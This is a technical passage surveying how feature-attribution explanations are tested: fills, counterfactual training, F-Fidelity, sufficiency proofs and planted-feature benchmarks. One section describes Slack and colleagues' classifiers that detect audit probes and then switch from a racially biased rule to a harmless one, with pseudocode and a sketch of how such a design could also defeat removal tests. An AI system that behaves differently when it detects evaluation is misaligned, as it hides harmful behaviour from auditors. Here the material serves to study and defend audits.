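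They think the problem lies in what determines the model's response. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. An explanation method then measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. The mask token is not in the dictionary, so the classifier never learned a sentiment for it. Its response therefore depends largely on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies built in by its design and settings, and on the random seed that set its starting values.

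Suppose two copies of the classifier differ only in their random seed. Both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.90 and the second gives it 0.20. The importance of "wonderful" is then 0.05 in the first copy and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. They call an explanation that conveys something else "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Random seeds also affect how models treat ordinary text, but to a lesser degree, because training data limit how much two copies of a model can disagree about a word like "wonderful". The data place almost no limit on disagreement about a symbol the copies were never trained to classify.

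Their remedy is counterfactual training. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the fill in place of the rest. Across six text datasets, this training lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 percentage points, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between fills.

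It also changed the explanations' scores. The table shows sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better) on SNLI sentence pairs. Anchors searches for words that almost always keep the label the same when the rest of the text varies. "Best random set" is the best-scoring of up to about 1,000 random sets of words.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, after counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, after counterfactual training |
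|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Best random set | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |

On sufficiency, Anchors scored better than LIME in the ordinary model but worse after counterfactual training. In the last row, random search found sets of words that made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. After training, the best sets it found left the model 15 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make high scores easier to get, because more easily found sets of words push confidence to one extreme. This suggests that many subsets, including the pixel subsets of Carter and colleagues, seem sufficient partly because of the fill.

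Even with counterfactual training, the result depends on what people choose to teach the model about fragments. Hase and colleagues train the model to give fragments the original label, whereas Feng and colleagues trained theirs to be unsure about fragments. Both methods teach the model how to respond to missing words, but the same explanation could score differently under each. Training with the original labels has a clearer meaning. If a fragment contains little information about the label, the model should learn to predict with low confidence, because similar fragments have different labels in the training data.

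Other researchers have made gaps part of a model's ordinary training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies a similar method to the language model RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore masked words, which teaches it what a position with no information means. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

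Training a model on randomly masked inputs exposes it to the fill, but not necessarily to the pattern of gaps that an explanation produces. There are 4,845 ways to remove four words from a 20-word sentence, and an explanation may lead to the one that removes every word of praise. The model then has to generalise to that case.

### Testing a fine-tuned copy

F-Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes a copy of the original model on inputs with random parts missing. Because this training uses no explanations, the copy cannot learn to infer the label from the shape of the missing parts. The same copy can be used to evaluate every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

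The removal test then deletes a random part of the flagged features, and never more of the input than the copy has learned to handle. The share of flagged features it removes is the smaller of

α and β × n / s,

where α is the intended share, β is the largest share of the input removed in training, n is the number of features and s is the number flagged. Suppose an explanation flags 4,000 of 10,000 pixels, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The test would have removed 2,000 pixels, but the limit is 1,000, so it removes a quarter of the flagged pixels.

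Zheng and colleagues checked the method by replacing 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of an explanation with noise. They assumed that more noise makes an explanation worse, so a sound test should rank the six versions from least to most noise. The table shows the correlations for removal tests on two image collections, where 1 means the expected order and −1 means the reverse.

| Images and explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
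|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM explanations in almost exactly the wrong order, with the noisiest first. Label leakage could explain this, because Grad-CAM flags a compact region whose outline may reveal the object, and noise breaks up the outline. Only the removal tests had this problem. Keep-only tests put the versions in the right order in all four rows, even without fine-tuning. But keep-only tests are not always more reliable. On boiler sensor readings, their correlation was only 0.22 without fine-tuning, compared with 0.86 with F-Fidelity.

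The check depends on the original explanation being better than noise, because adding noise to an explanation that is worse than random improves it. That assumption is reasonable for SmoothGrad-Squared, which did well in ROAR. It is less secure for integrated gradients, which Zheng and colleagues used for text and sensor data, because that method scored below random on photographs in ROAR.

F-Fidelity shares ROAR's basic limitation, though to a smaller degree. Fine-tuning changes the original model less than training from scratch does, but it can still change which features the model relies on. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore recommend testing the model exactly as deployed. They argue that this is what matters for an audit, and it takes minutes instead of hours. However, the result again includes the model's response to fill it wasn't trained on. A developer who has not yet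 released a model can avoid this trade-off by training it on inputs with gaps, then deploying and testing that same model.

### Two fills and two verdicts

Basu and Chakraborty kept each model fixed and varied what filled the rest of the input. They tested attention-based and gradient-based explanations on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English tasks. In each test, they kept the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the explanation ranked highest. They either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, excluding tokens known to indicate a label. They then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the top-ranked tokens beat. They counted a win rate above 55% as positive evidence for an explanation and one below 50% as worse than chance.

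They illustrate the procedure with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a confidence of 0.78. An empty text gets 0.50. The explanation flags "gorgeous" and "seductive". With everything else deleted, confidence is 0.72, so the two words retain

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

of the original signal. They beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. When borrowed words such as "a" and "an" take the place of the deleted ones, confidence is 0.61. The retained share falls to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. Basu and Chakraborty label this second result "weakly faithful", although by their own scale anything above 60% is "faithful".

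The 50 random sets also include many repeats, because the phrase has only five words, ignoring the commas, and so only ten possible pairs. One draw in ten should be the flagged pair itself, which counts as a tie, not a win. A win rate of 92% is therefore about what we would expect if "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat every other pair. Even so, the study's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4) / (50 + 1), or 0.098, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. For very short texts, this test can't provide strong evidence about a single explanation, so the averages over 500 examples per task matter more.

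Some of those averages depend heavily on the fill.

| Model, task and explanation | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with borrowed words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

In the first row, changing the fill moves the win rate by 44 points. It also changes which explanation looks better for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Attention is slightly ahead of the gradient with deletion, but about 41 points behind with borrowed words. Changing the fill moved the result across the 55% threshold in five of the 28 comparisons for attention. The choice of fill therefore often makes no difference to the conclusion, but nobody can tell in advance when it will.

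Comparing with random sets should have prevented some of this, because the random texts have the same fill and number of gaps. But one text can still be stranger than another with the same number of gaps. For example, "gorgeous seductive" could pass for part of a review, while "a movie" has no sentiment. Borrowed words cause a different problem because they can add evidence of their own.

Hase and colleagues met a similar problem when they compared five fills, using the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar each fill was to the model. Averaging over words that a language model considered likely in each gap should produce the most natural text, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best fill. This is probably because natural words can mislead. For example, replacing "not" with "very" in a review leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning.

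No single fill is best for all models either. In the same comparison, the mask token was one of the two least harmful fills for BERT and RoBERTa, which learned to use it in their general training. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word, and its training included no such symbol. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words in GPT-2's input with special symbols, the win rate for attention on film reviews was about 13%, compared with 59.8% when they deleted the words.

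With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had a win rate below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty warn that such explanations actively mislead users. In some examples, the gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "a" and missed "gorgeous". But most of the 18 win rates were between 40% and 50%, and a ranking with no information would also score somewhat below 50% on short texts, because ties never count as wins. So many of these explanations were probably closer to useless than to reliably wrong.

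Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for at least two fills and treating any disagreement between them as real uncertainty. This is good advice for models that nobody can retrain. Agreement is not conclusive, however, because both fills could disturb a model in similar ways.

### Counting the words that remain

A comparison can be unfair even when every explanation is tested with the same fill. Some newer tests for language models keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so that they can use the whole range of scores without a cut-off. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that methods assigning higher scores keep more words and may do better for that reason alone.

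Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps an average of 1.64 words and the second keeps 2.4. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same average share of words. Here, raising the first method's scores to the power 0.5 makes them equal to the second's, so neither method has an unfair advantage. They repeat the test for different shares because one method may be best at finding a few sufficient words and another at finding all the words that matter.

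In the paper that introduced Grad-ELLM, which tested Llama and Mistral models, no method was best at every share of words kept in the keep-only version. Grad-ELLM did well in the removal version. The correction equalises how many words remain but doesn't change the fill, a list of zeros in place of each missing word. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, zeros were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token.

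*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) corrects for the fill by adjusting the model's output. In its experiments, a linear correction of the class scores was enough to reduce the distortion from missing features, without retraining the model. According to the paper, the distortion may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

### Refusals and stored knowledge

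Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that refusals and stored knowledge make removal tests unreliable for large language models. A model may refuse to respond because the altered text looks unnatural, or it may still report a sentiment after a researcher has removed every word that expresses one.

If a model refuses to answer after words are deleted, a simple scoring program would count the changed output as evidence that those words mattered. But the model may have refused only because the remaining text was unreadable. Researchers can reduce this error by counting refusals separately and checking how often random deletions of the same size produce them. They also need to repeat each test, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and even a missing comma can change its answer.

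A model that can answer from stored knowledge may use the words an explanation identifies when they are present, yet give the same answer without them, as with the missing "Broncos". The simplest conclusion from an unchanged answer is that the explanation was wrong, a reading Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, but a removal test can't reveal whether the model used the words when they were there. A transplant test sometimes can show this. If a passage says that a fictional France has its capital in Lyon, a model that answers "Lyon" instead of "Paris" is using the passage.

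### Classifiers that recognise a probe

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers deliberately built to respond to strange inputs, whereas everything so far assumes that such responses are accidental. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of an input, which often look quite unlike real data. The classifiers therefore combine a biased rule, a harmless rule, and a detector that separates real inputs from altered ones.

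```
if the detector judges the input to be real:
    answer with the biased rule
otherwise:
    answer with the harmless rule
```

One dataset contains the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased rule labels defendants high-risk if they are African American and uses no other information. The harmless rule uses only an invented feature unrelated to race. The detector is a random forest trained on real records and altered copies.

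LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test set, even though the classifier's decisions on real records depended entirely on race. In one example, LIME's weight for race changed from −0.42 to 0. SHAP was harder to fool, but race still lost first place for 84% of the defendants. Hiding the bias from SHAP also reduced it, because the classifier's detector sometimes mistook a real record for an altered one. The disguised classifier agreed with the biased rule on only 91% of real records, and on 75% in a dataset about crime rates and 80% in one about credit.

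The attack can work with an imperfect detector. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was above 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at an F1 score of around 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. A classifier built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, so running both methods offers some protection against someone who prepared for only one.

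The design that Slack and colleagues used to attack explanations could also defeat a test of those explanations. For example, the biased rule might label an African American defendant high-risk when the harmless rule would give the same label because the invented feature is 1. If a removal test replaces race with an impossible value, the detector is triggered and the harmless rule takes over. The label stays the same, so race looks unimportant. Replacing the invented feature with an impossible value also triggers the detector, but now the harmless rule may give a different label. The false explanation passes the test, and it would also beat a random baseline.

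A more realistic change would probably expose this classifier. If an auditor changes only the defendant's recorded race to another value in the data, the new record may look like a real person's. The detector would then pass it to the biased rule, which would reverse the label.

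## What logic and a simple model say about passing a test

Two one-line classifiers show what a test can establish, because we know in advance exactly how they work.

### Two reasons for one label

Suppose a classifier answers yes if an input has

(A and B) or C.

The input has features A, B and C, and replacing a feature with the fill makes it absent. The label is yes if C is present or if A and B are both present. Changing it to no requires removing C and either A or B, so the smallest removals that flip the label are {A, C} and {B, C}.

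An explanation that names only C passes the keep-only test, because C alone still gives a yes. It passes the transplant test too, because adding C to any input labelled no changes the answer. But it fails the removal test, because A and B still give a yes when C is gone.

| Features named | Keep-only | Transplant | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | pass | pass | fail |
| A, B | pass | pass | fail |
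| A, C | pass | pass | pass |
| A, B, C | pass | pass | pass |
| A | fail | pass only if the other input has B | fail |

The explanation {A, C} passes all three tests but leaves out B, which matters exactly as much as A. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that an explanation is complete.

The scores behind an explanation can also mislead. Deleting any one feature leaves the answer at yes, so single deletion gives all three an importance of zero. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, SHAP gives C a score of 2/3 and A and B 1/6 each. Whether this ranking passes the removal test depends on the cut-off. Flagging only the top feature gives {C}, which fails, while flagging the top two gives C and either A or B, which passes.

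### How explanations and adversarial examples constrain each other

Every sufficient set in this example shares a feature with every set that flips the label. The flipping sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. The sufficient set {C} shares C with both, while {A, B} shares A with the first and B with the second. This must be so, because if a sufficient set and a flipping set shared no feature, someone could change the flipping set while leaving the sufficient set alone, and the label would have to both change and stay the same.

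Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every flipping set is sufficient. The features outside it cannot include a whole flipping set, so no change to them can flip the label. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that the minimal sufficient sets for an input are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every flipping set, and that the same holds with the two kinds swapped. Anyone with a complete list of one kind can therefore work out the other.

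A year earlier, *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved a version that is not tied to a single input. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a label in every input that has them, and a counterexample as a minimal set of values that rules the label out. Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. To build an adversarial example, an attacker takes the counterexample closest to the input and changes only the features where the two differ. For the input with A, B and C, that means removing C and either A or B. The theorem covers any change of label, including changes that people would agree with, as in this example.

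The researchers showed this on small networks that distinguish handwritten 5s from 6s. They made every pixel black or white and let only a chosen patch vary, because whole images have too many explanations to list. For one 5, the patch had 20 pixels, and the label was "5" unless all 20 were white. Any single black pixel therefore guaranteed the label, so there were 20 correct one-pixel explanations. Each would fail a removal test if any other pixel in the patch was black.

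By the same logic, if the label survives a removal test, the remaining features are themselves sufficient, at least with that fill.

### A hundred pixels and no shape

The other classifier takes images of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It uses only 100 of the 784 pixels, which form its pattern:

score = 0.1 × (sum of the 100 pattern pixels) − 5

confidence in yes = 1 / (1 + exp(−score)).

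The score ranges from −5 when every pattern pixel is black (0.7% confidence) to 5 when every one is white (99.3% confidence). If the 100 pixels take random values between 0.5 and 1, they average 0.75 and their sum averages 75, which gives a score of 2.5 and a confidence of about 92%. The random variation mostly averages out over 100 pixels, so about 95% of such images get a confidence between 90% and 94%.

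Shuffling the values among the 100 pixels doesn't change the score, because the classifier only adds them up. The same values could form a neat drawing or television static. A correct pattern can therefore produce confident labels for meaningless images, as the digit patterns of Guo and colleagues did in 2017. But a correct pattern can also fail such a test if the noise is too dark. With random values between 0 and 1, the score averages zero and the confidence usually falls between 36% and 64%.

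Passing does not require a correct pattern either. The table shows the model's confidence in "yes" for several explanations of an image whose pattern pixels are all white. The fill is black, and in the last column the flagged pixels have random values between 0.5 and 1.

| Flagged pixels | Keep-only | Removal | Noise in flagged pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pattern | 99.3% | 0.7% | 92% |
| 100 pattern, 300 irrelevant | 99.3% | 0.7% | 92% |
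| all 784 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 92% |
| 80 pattern, 20 irrelevant | 95.3% | 4.7% | 73% |
| 50 pattern, 50 irrelevant | 50.0% | 50.0% | 22% |

Adding 300 irrelevant pixels to the explanation doesn't worsen its result, and flagging the entire image gives a perfect result. Irrelevant pixels worsen the result only when the number of flagged pixels is fixed, because each one then replaces a pattern pixel. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) met this problem in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* when they trained networks to output a sufficient set of features along with each label. They had to penalise large sets because the set of all features is always sufficient.

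Comparing the explanation with a random selection of the same number of pixels also reveals the padding. A random 100 pixels include about 13 from the pattern, which gives about 2% confidence in the keep-only test. A random 400 include about 51, which gives 53%. The padded explanation therefore beats random selection by about 47 percentage points, compared with 97 for the correct one.

Shrinking an explanation until it barely passes causes the opposite error, leaving out pixels that matter. With a black fill, any 51 of the 100 white pattern pixels keep the label at yes, so there are about 10²⁹ minimal sufficient sets. Each leaves out 49 pixels that count just as much as the 51 it includes.

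### One fill, most fills, every fill

Whether a set of features is sufficient depends on what may replace the other features. Bassan, Eliav and Gur distinguish three strengths of sufficiency. Let x be the input, S the flagged features, and f(x_S; z) the label when the features in S keep their values from x and all others take theirs from z.

- One fill: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for a particular z, such as a black image.
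- Most fills: f(x_S; z) = f(x) with a probability of at least 1 − δ when z comes from a stated distribution.
- Every fill: f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z in a stated range.

The pixel-adding classifier shows how much these can differ. For the image with all 100 pattern pixels white, the table lists how many of those pixels must stay fixed to keep the answer at yes.

| What replaces the other pixels | Pattern pixels needed |
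|---|---|
| white | 0 |
| mid-grey (0.5) | 1 |
| random values from 0 to 1, for at least 95% of fills | 10 |
| any values from 0 to 1 | 51 |
| black | 51 |

The claims that one pixel is enough and that 51 are needed can both be true of the same classifier and image. Black is the worst possible fill here, so passing with black proves sufficiency under every fill. Passing with black would not prove this for a network in which dark pixels can also count as evidence.

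Most keep-only tests use a single fill, such as black, zeros or a mask token. The pixel search by Carter and colleagues also used one, the average colour. Keep-only tests with random values sample from many fills, but one draw per input is little evidence about that input's explanation. If 100 independent draws for the same input all keep the label, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such fills would change it. This bound applies only to the chosen distribution of fills, and the choice matters, as the large differences in results between deletion and borrowed words have shown.

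A transplant test is a keep-only test whose fill is a real input with a different label. The test is demanding because the fill contains evidence for another class. Using many recipient inputs tries many such fills.

An attack on the unflagged features searches a range of fills for one that changes the label. If it finds one, the flagged features are not sufficient under every fill in that range. If it fails, they still might not be, because a better attack might succeed. A removal test replaces the flagged features with a single fill. If the label changes, the unflagged features are not sufficient under every fill.

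### Proof and its cost

To prove sufficiency under every fill, researchers use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a toy network that gives one class a score of 15 and the other 46. They fix two of the three features and let the third take any value from 0 to 1. The first score then ranges from 15 to 22 and the second from 46 to 55. The second class always scores higher, so the two fixed features guarantee the label.

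The standard algorithm for finding a small sufficient set starts with all the features fixed and goes through them one at a time, letting a feature vary only if the verifier can prove that the label will stay the same. To speed this up, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge units that behave alike, which gives a smaller network whose output ranges contain those of the original. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, they split some of the merged units and try again.

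They compared the results with those of Anchors and Carter and colleagues' search on 100 images from each of three collections. The table shows how often each method's sets were sufficient and the average time per image.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.56 s | 3%, 1.17 s | 17%, 0.14 s |
| Search of Carter and colleagues | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
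| Proof, original network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| Proof, merged units | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Even with merging, a proof for one small picture of a traffic sign took almost three hours. The networks were also small, and the one for digits had seven hidden layers of 200 units.

In these results, "every fill" also means only fills that change each unflagged pixel by at most 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Black and average-colour fills lie far outside that range, so these proofs do not cover them. The low scores of the other two methods do not refute the claims made for those methods, since neither comes with a guarantee against the worst possible fill.

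With such a small range, the proof largely reflects how robust the network is. In the pixel-adding classifier, lowering all 100 white pattern pixels by 0.01 reduces the score only from 5 to 4.9. The label stays the same even with no pixels fixed, so the smallest provable explanation is empty. A fragile network would need a long explanation even if it relied on the same pixels.

Wider ranges are harder for verifiers. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) allowed changes of 0.25 in pixel values for a digit network with about 230,000 non-linear units. Many of the verifier's attempts ran out of time, and the resulting explanation covered much of the image. The standard method includes every pixel it can't clear, so a pixel may be in a provable explanation only because the computer ran out of time. De Palma and colleagues therefore mark the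 pixels that timed out as unknown and separate them from pixels for which the verifier found a change that flips the label. For one digit, these flipping pixels covered only a small area and pointed to a recognisable change of shape.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even for one fill, so no known method is fast in every case, and faster computers alone will not change that. The problem is harder still when the set must be sufficient for every fill, because the search must check many sets, each against all possible fills. Even approximating the size of the smallest set is hard in general.

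Models that add up a separate contribution from each feature are an exception. In the pixel-adding classifier, you can fix pixels one at a time, starting with those that could lower the score most, until the rest can no longer flip the label. This doesn't work for the classifier with A, B and C, because A's effect depends on B. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that the full difficulty returns even when each interaction involves at most a fixed number of features.

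They offer two ways around this. If the interactions overlap little, their method can still find the smallest set. Otherwise they use a stricter definition, under which each part of the model may receive a different value for the same unflagged feature. Suppose two parts contribute −2 and 3 when an unflagged feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is always 1, so the label cannot change. But if the two parts can receive different values, the total can fall to −4, and the stricter definition rejects a set that is sufficient. Any set it accepts is sufficient, though perhaps larger than necessary. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, also from 2026, acknowledges that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so these methods cannot yet provide proofs for the largest classifiers.

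### What an importance score cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees only a feature's importance score and wants to know how the model responds to changes in that feature near the input. For example, does raising the feature raise the output, or does the output stay the same? Their theorem has four main conditions:

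- The explanation method is complete, which means that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image or the training data.
- The method is linear. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question.
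- The possible models include ones that behave in any of the ways being compared near the input and follow simple, piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Under these conditions, any rule for choosing between two kinds of local behaviour from the score alone satisfies

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity.

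If the question is whether the model responds to a feature, sensitivity is how often the rule correctly detects a response, and 1 − specificity is how often it reports a response that isn't there. Both rates are for the models on which the rule does worst. A coin flip does equally well, with both rates at 0.5.

For example, suppose a model has one feature, which is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, and the model outputs 0.6 for the input and 0.4 for the baseline. A complete method must give the feature a score of 0.2, the difference between the two outputs, whether the output rises, falls or stays flat near the input. If the baseline output were also 0.6, the score would be zero, however steeply the output changed near the input.

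The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. It does not cover gradients, because they are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect a response to sufficiently small changes. Knowing that the model is linear also removes the problem. The theorem also leaves open whether a score can correctly predict the result of a removal test that replaces features with the baseline itself, because the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. The theorem is more relevant to attacks that make small changes to flagged features.

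It is also about the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on tables of data, but no method did so on images. The image result is less surprising than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel, which seldom has much effect by itself.

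The proposed alternative is to test the model's behaviour directly, without a feature-importance explanation, by running the model on many altered inputs. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a response of the specified size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### How much a pass should count

A pass supports an explanation to the extent that it would have been less likely if a rival explanation were right. In terms of odds,

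odds after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if the explanation is right) / (chance of a pass if the rival is right).

Suppose noise placed in the pattern for the digit 2 gets the label "2" 90% of the time if the pattern shows what the network relies on, and 10% of the time if the flagged pixels are no better than random ones. A pass then multiplies the odds of the first possibility over the second by 9, so someone who began at 50% should now be 90% sure of the first. A more serious alternative is that the pattern merely outlines an average 2, so that noise inside it makes a ragged 2. If that would pass 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and raises belief from 50% to 53%. A failure would be more informative, halving the odds and lowering belief from 50% to 33%.

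The same calculation applies to real tests. The keep-only result of Guo and colleagues favours their patterns over noise by roughly five to one, but it gives no reason to favour them over the pixels most often lit in each class, because nobody measured how often those pixels pass.

Repeating a test adds little evidence when the passes are not independent. Ten independent passes, each multiplying the odds by 1.125, would raise belief from 50% to 76%. But if noise in the outline makes a ragged 2 in one image, it will probably do so in the next nine, so those passes are not independent.

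A test is more useful when the rival explanations predict different results. Suppose one person thinks a classifier answers yes only when C is present, and another thinks the rule is (A and B) or C. Keeping only C or transplanting it can't show which of them is right, because both expect a yes. Removing C from an input that has all three features can, in one run, because the first person expects a no and the second a yes. The equivalent test for the padded explanation of the pixel-adding classifier puts bright noise in the 300 doubtful pixels and leaves the other 100 black. The confidence stays at 0.7%, so those 300 pixels do not belong in the explanation.

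## Tests on models whose important features are known

Reading a one-line classifier shows which features it relies on. Researchers can get close to this certainty with a real network by planting a feature. They add a marker, such as a made-up word or a watermark, to the training data, let it determine the label, and train a network on that data. If the network relies on the marker, a faithful explanation should flag it.

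Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early benchmark of this kind, which compares explanations across pairs of models and pairs of inputs. It is difficult to make sure that the model uses the marker. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that generate the labels in the data from those that influence the model, which can differ. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found such a case in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the label. A network could classify the pictures accurately from the animal, the background or both. Because the benchmark treated the background as the correct answer, a correct explanation of a network that used the animal would have scored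 poorly.

### Made-up words in film reviews

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted words in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They used three rules:

- One word: "#0" or "#1" gives the label.
- Word in context: "#0" or "#1" gives the label, but only if another special word is also present.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

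They inserted the words at random positions in existing texts, relabelled those texts according to the rule, and added them to the original training data. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Both correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts with planted words. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label.

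The table shows the results for short reviews. A score of 1 means that the explanation always ranked the planted words highest. A random ranking would put a single planted word first in a 20-word review about 5% of the time.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
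| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but turn them into scores differently. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the method has to reduce to one score. Taking the mean lets positive and negative values cancel, so a gradient of (3, −3) scores 0, even though its length is 4.2. For BERT, using the length gives a nearly perfect explanation, while using the mean gives a poor one. The type of model matters as much. Multiplying the gradient by the input always found the single word in the LSTM but only 29% of the time in BERT.

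The scores near 0.50 are harder to judge. Every test text for the two-word rules contains both words, so a model that relied on only one of them could still get every label right. Training discourages this, because some ordinary reviews contain one of the words and keep their original label, but the accuracy checks do not rule it out. If the LSTM relied mostly on one word, 0.50 would be too low a score for an explanation that found only that word. This is probably not the main reason for the scores near 0.50, since other methods often found both words in the same LSTMs.

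### Watermarks on pictures with random labels

Zhou and colleagues made sure that their networks needed the planted feature by randomly flipping some of the original labels, keeping each one with probability r. A network that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger, which is no better than chance when r is 0.5.

Researchers trained 100 networks on photographs of similar bird species with random labels. In every picture with one of the two labels, they added a watermark or changed the blur, brightness, hue or noise in part of the image. 70% of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. A network that guessed would have less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of reaching that accuracy on 200 test images.

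Almost all the importance should therefore fall in the altered region. SHAP came closest of the five methods, placing an average of 69% of the importance there. The region covered 40% of the picture, so a random map would place 40% there.

Some of the missing 31% may still be correct. A network may detect that a patch is unusually bright by comparing it with the rest of the picture. The rest of the picture contains no information about the label by itself, but the network can still rely on it, just as the linear model discussed with ROAR relied on a feature that only cancelled a disturbance. Detecting a watermark should require less comparison, and the methods often did better when the watermark was present than when its absence indicated the label.

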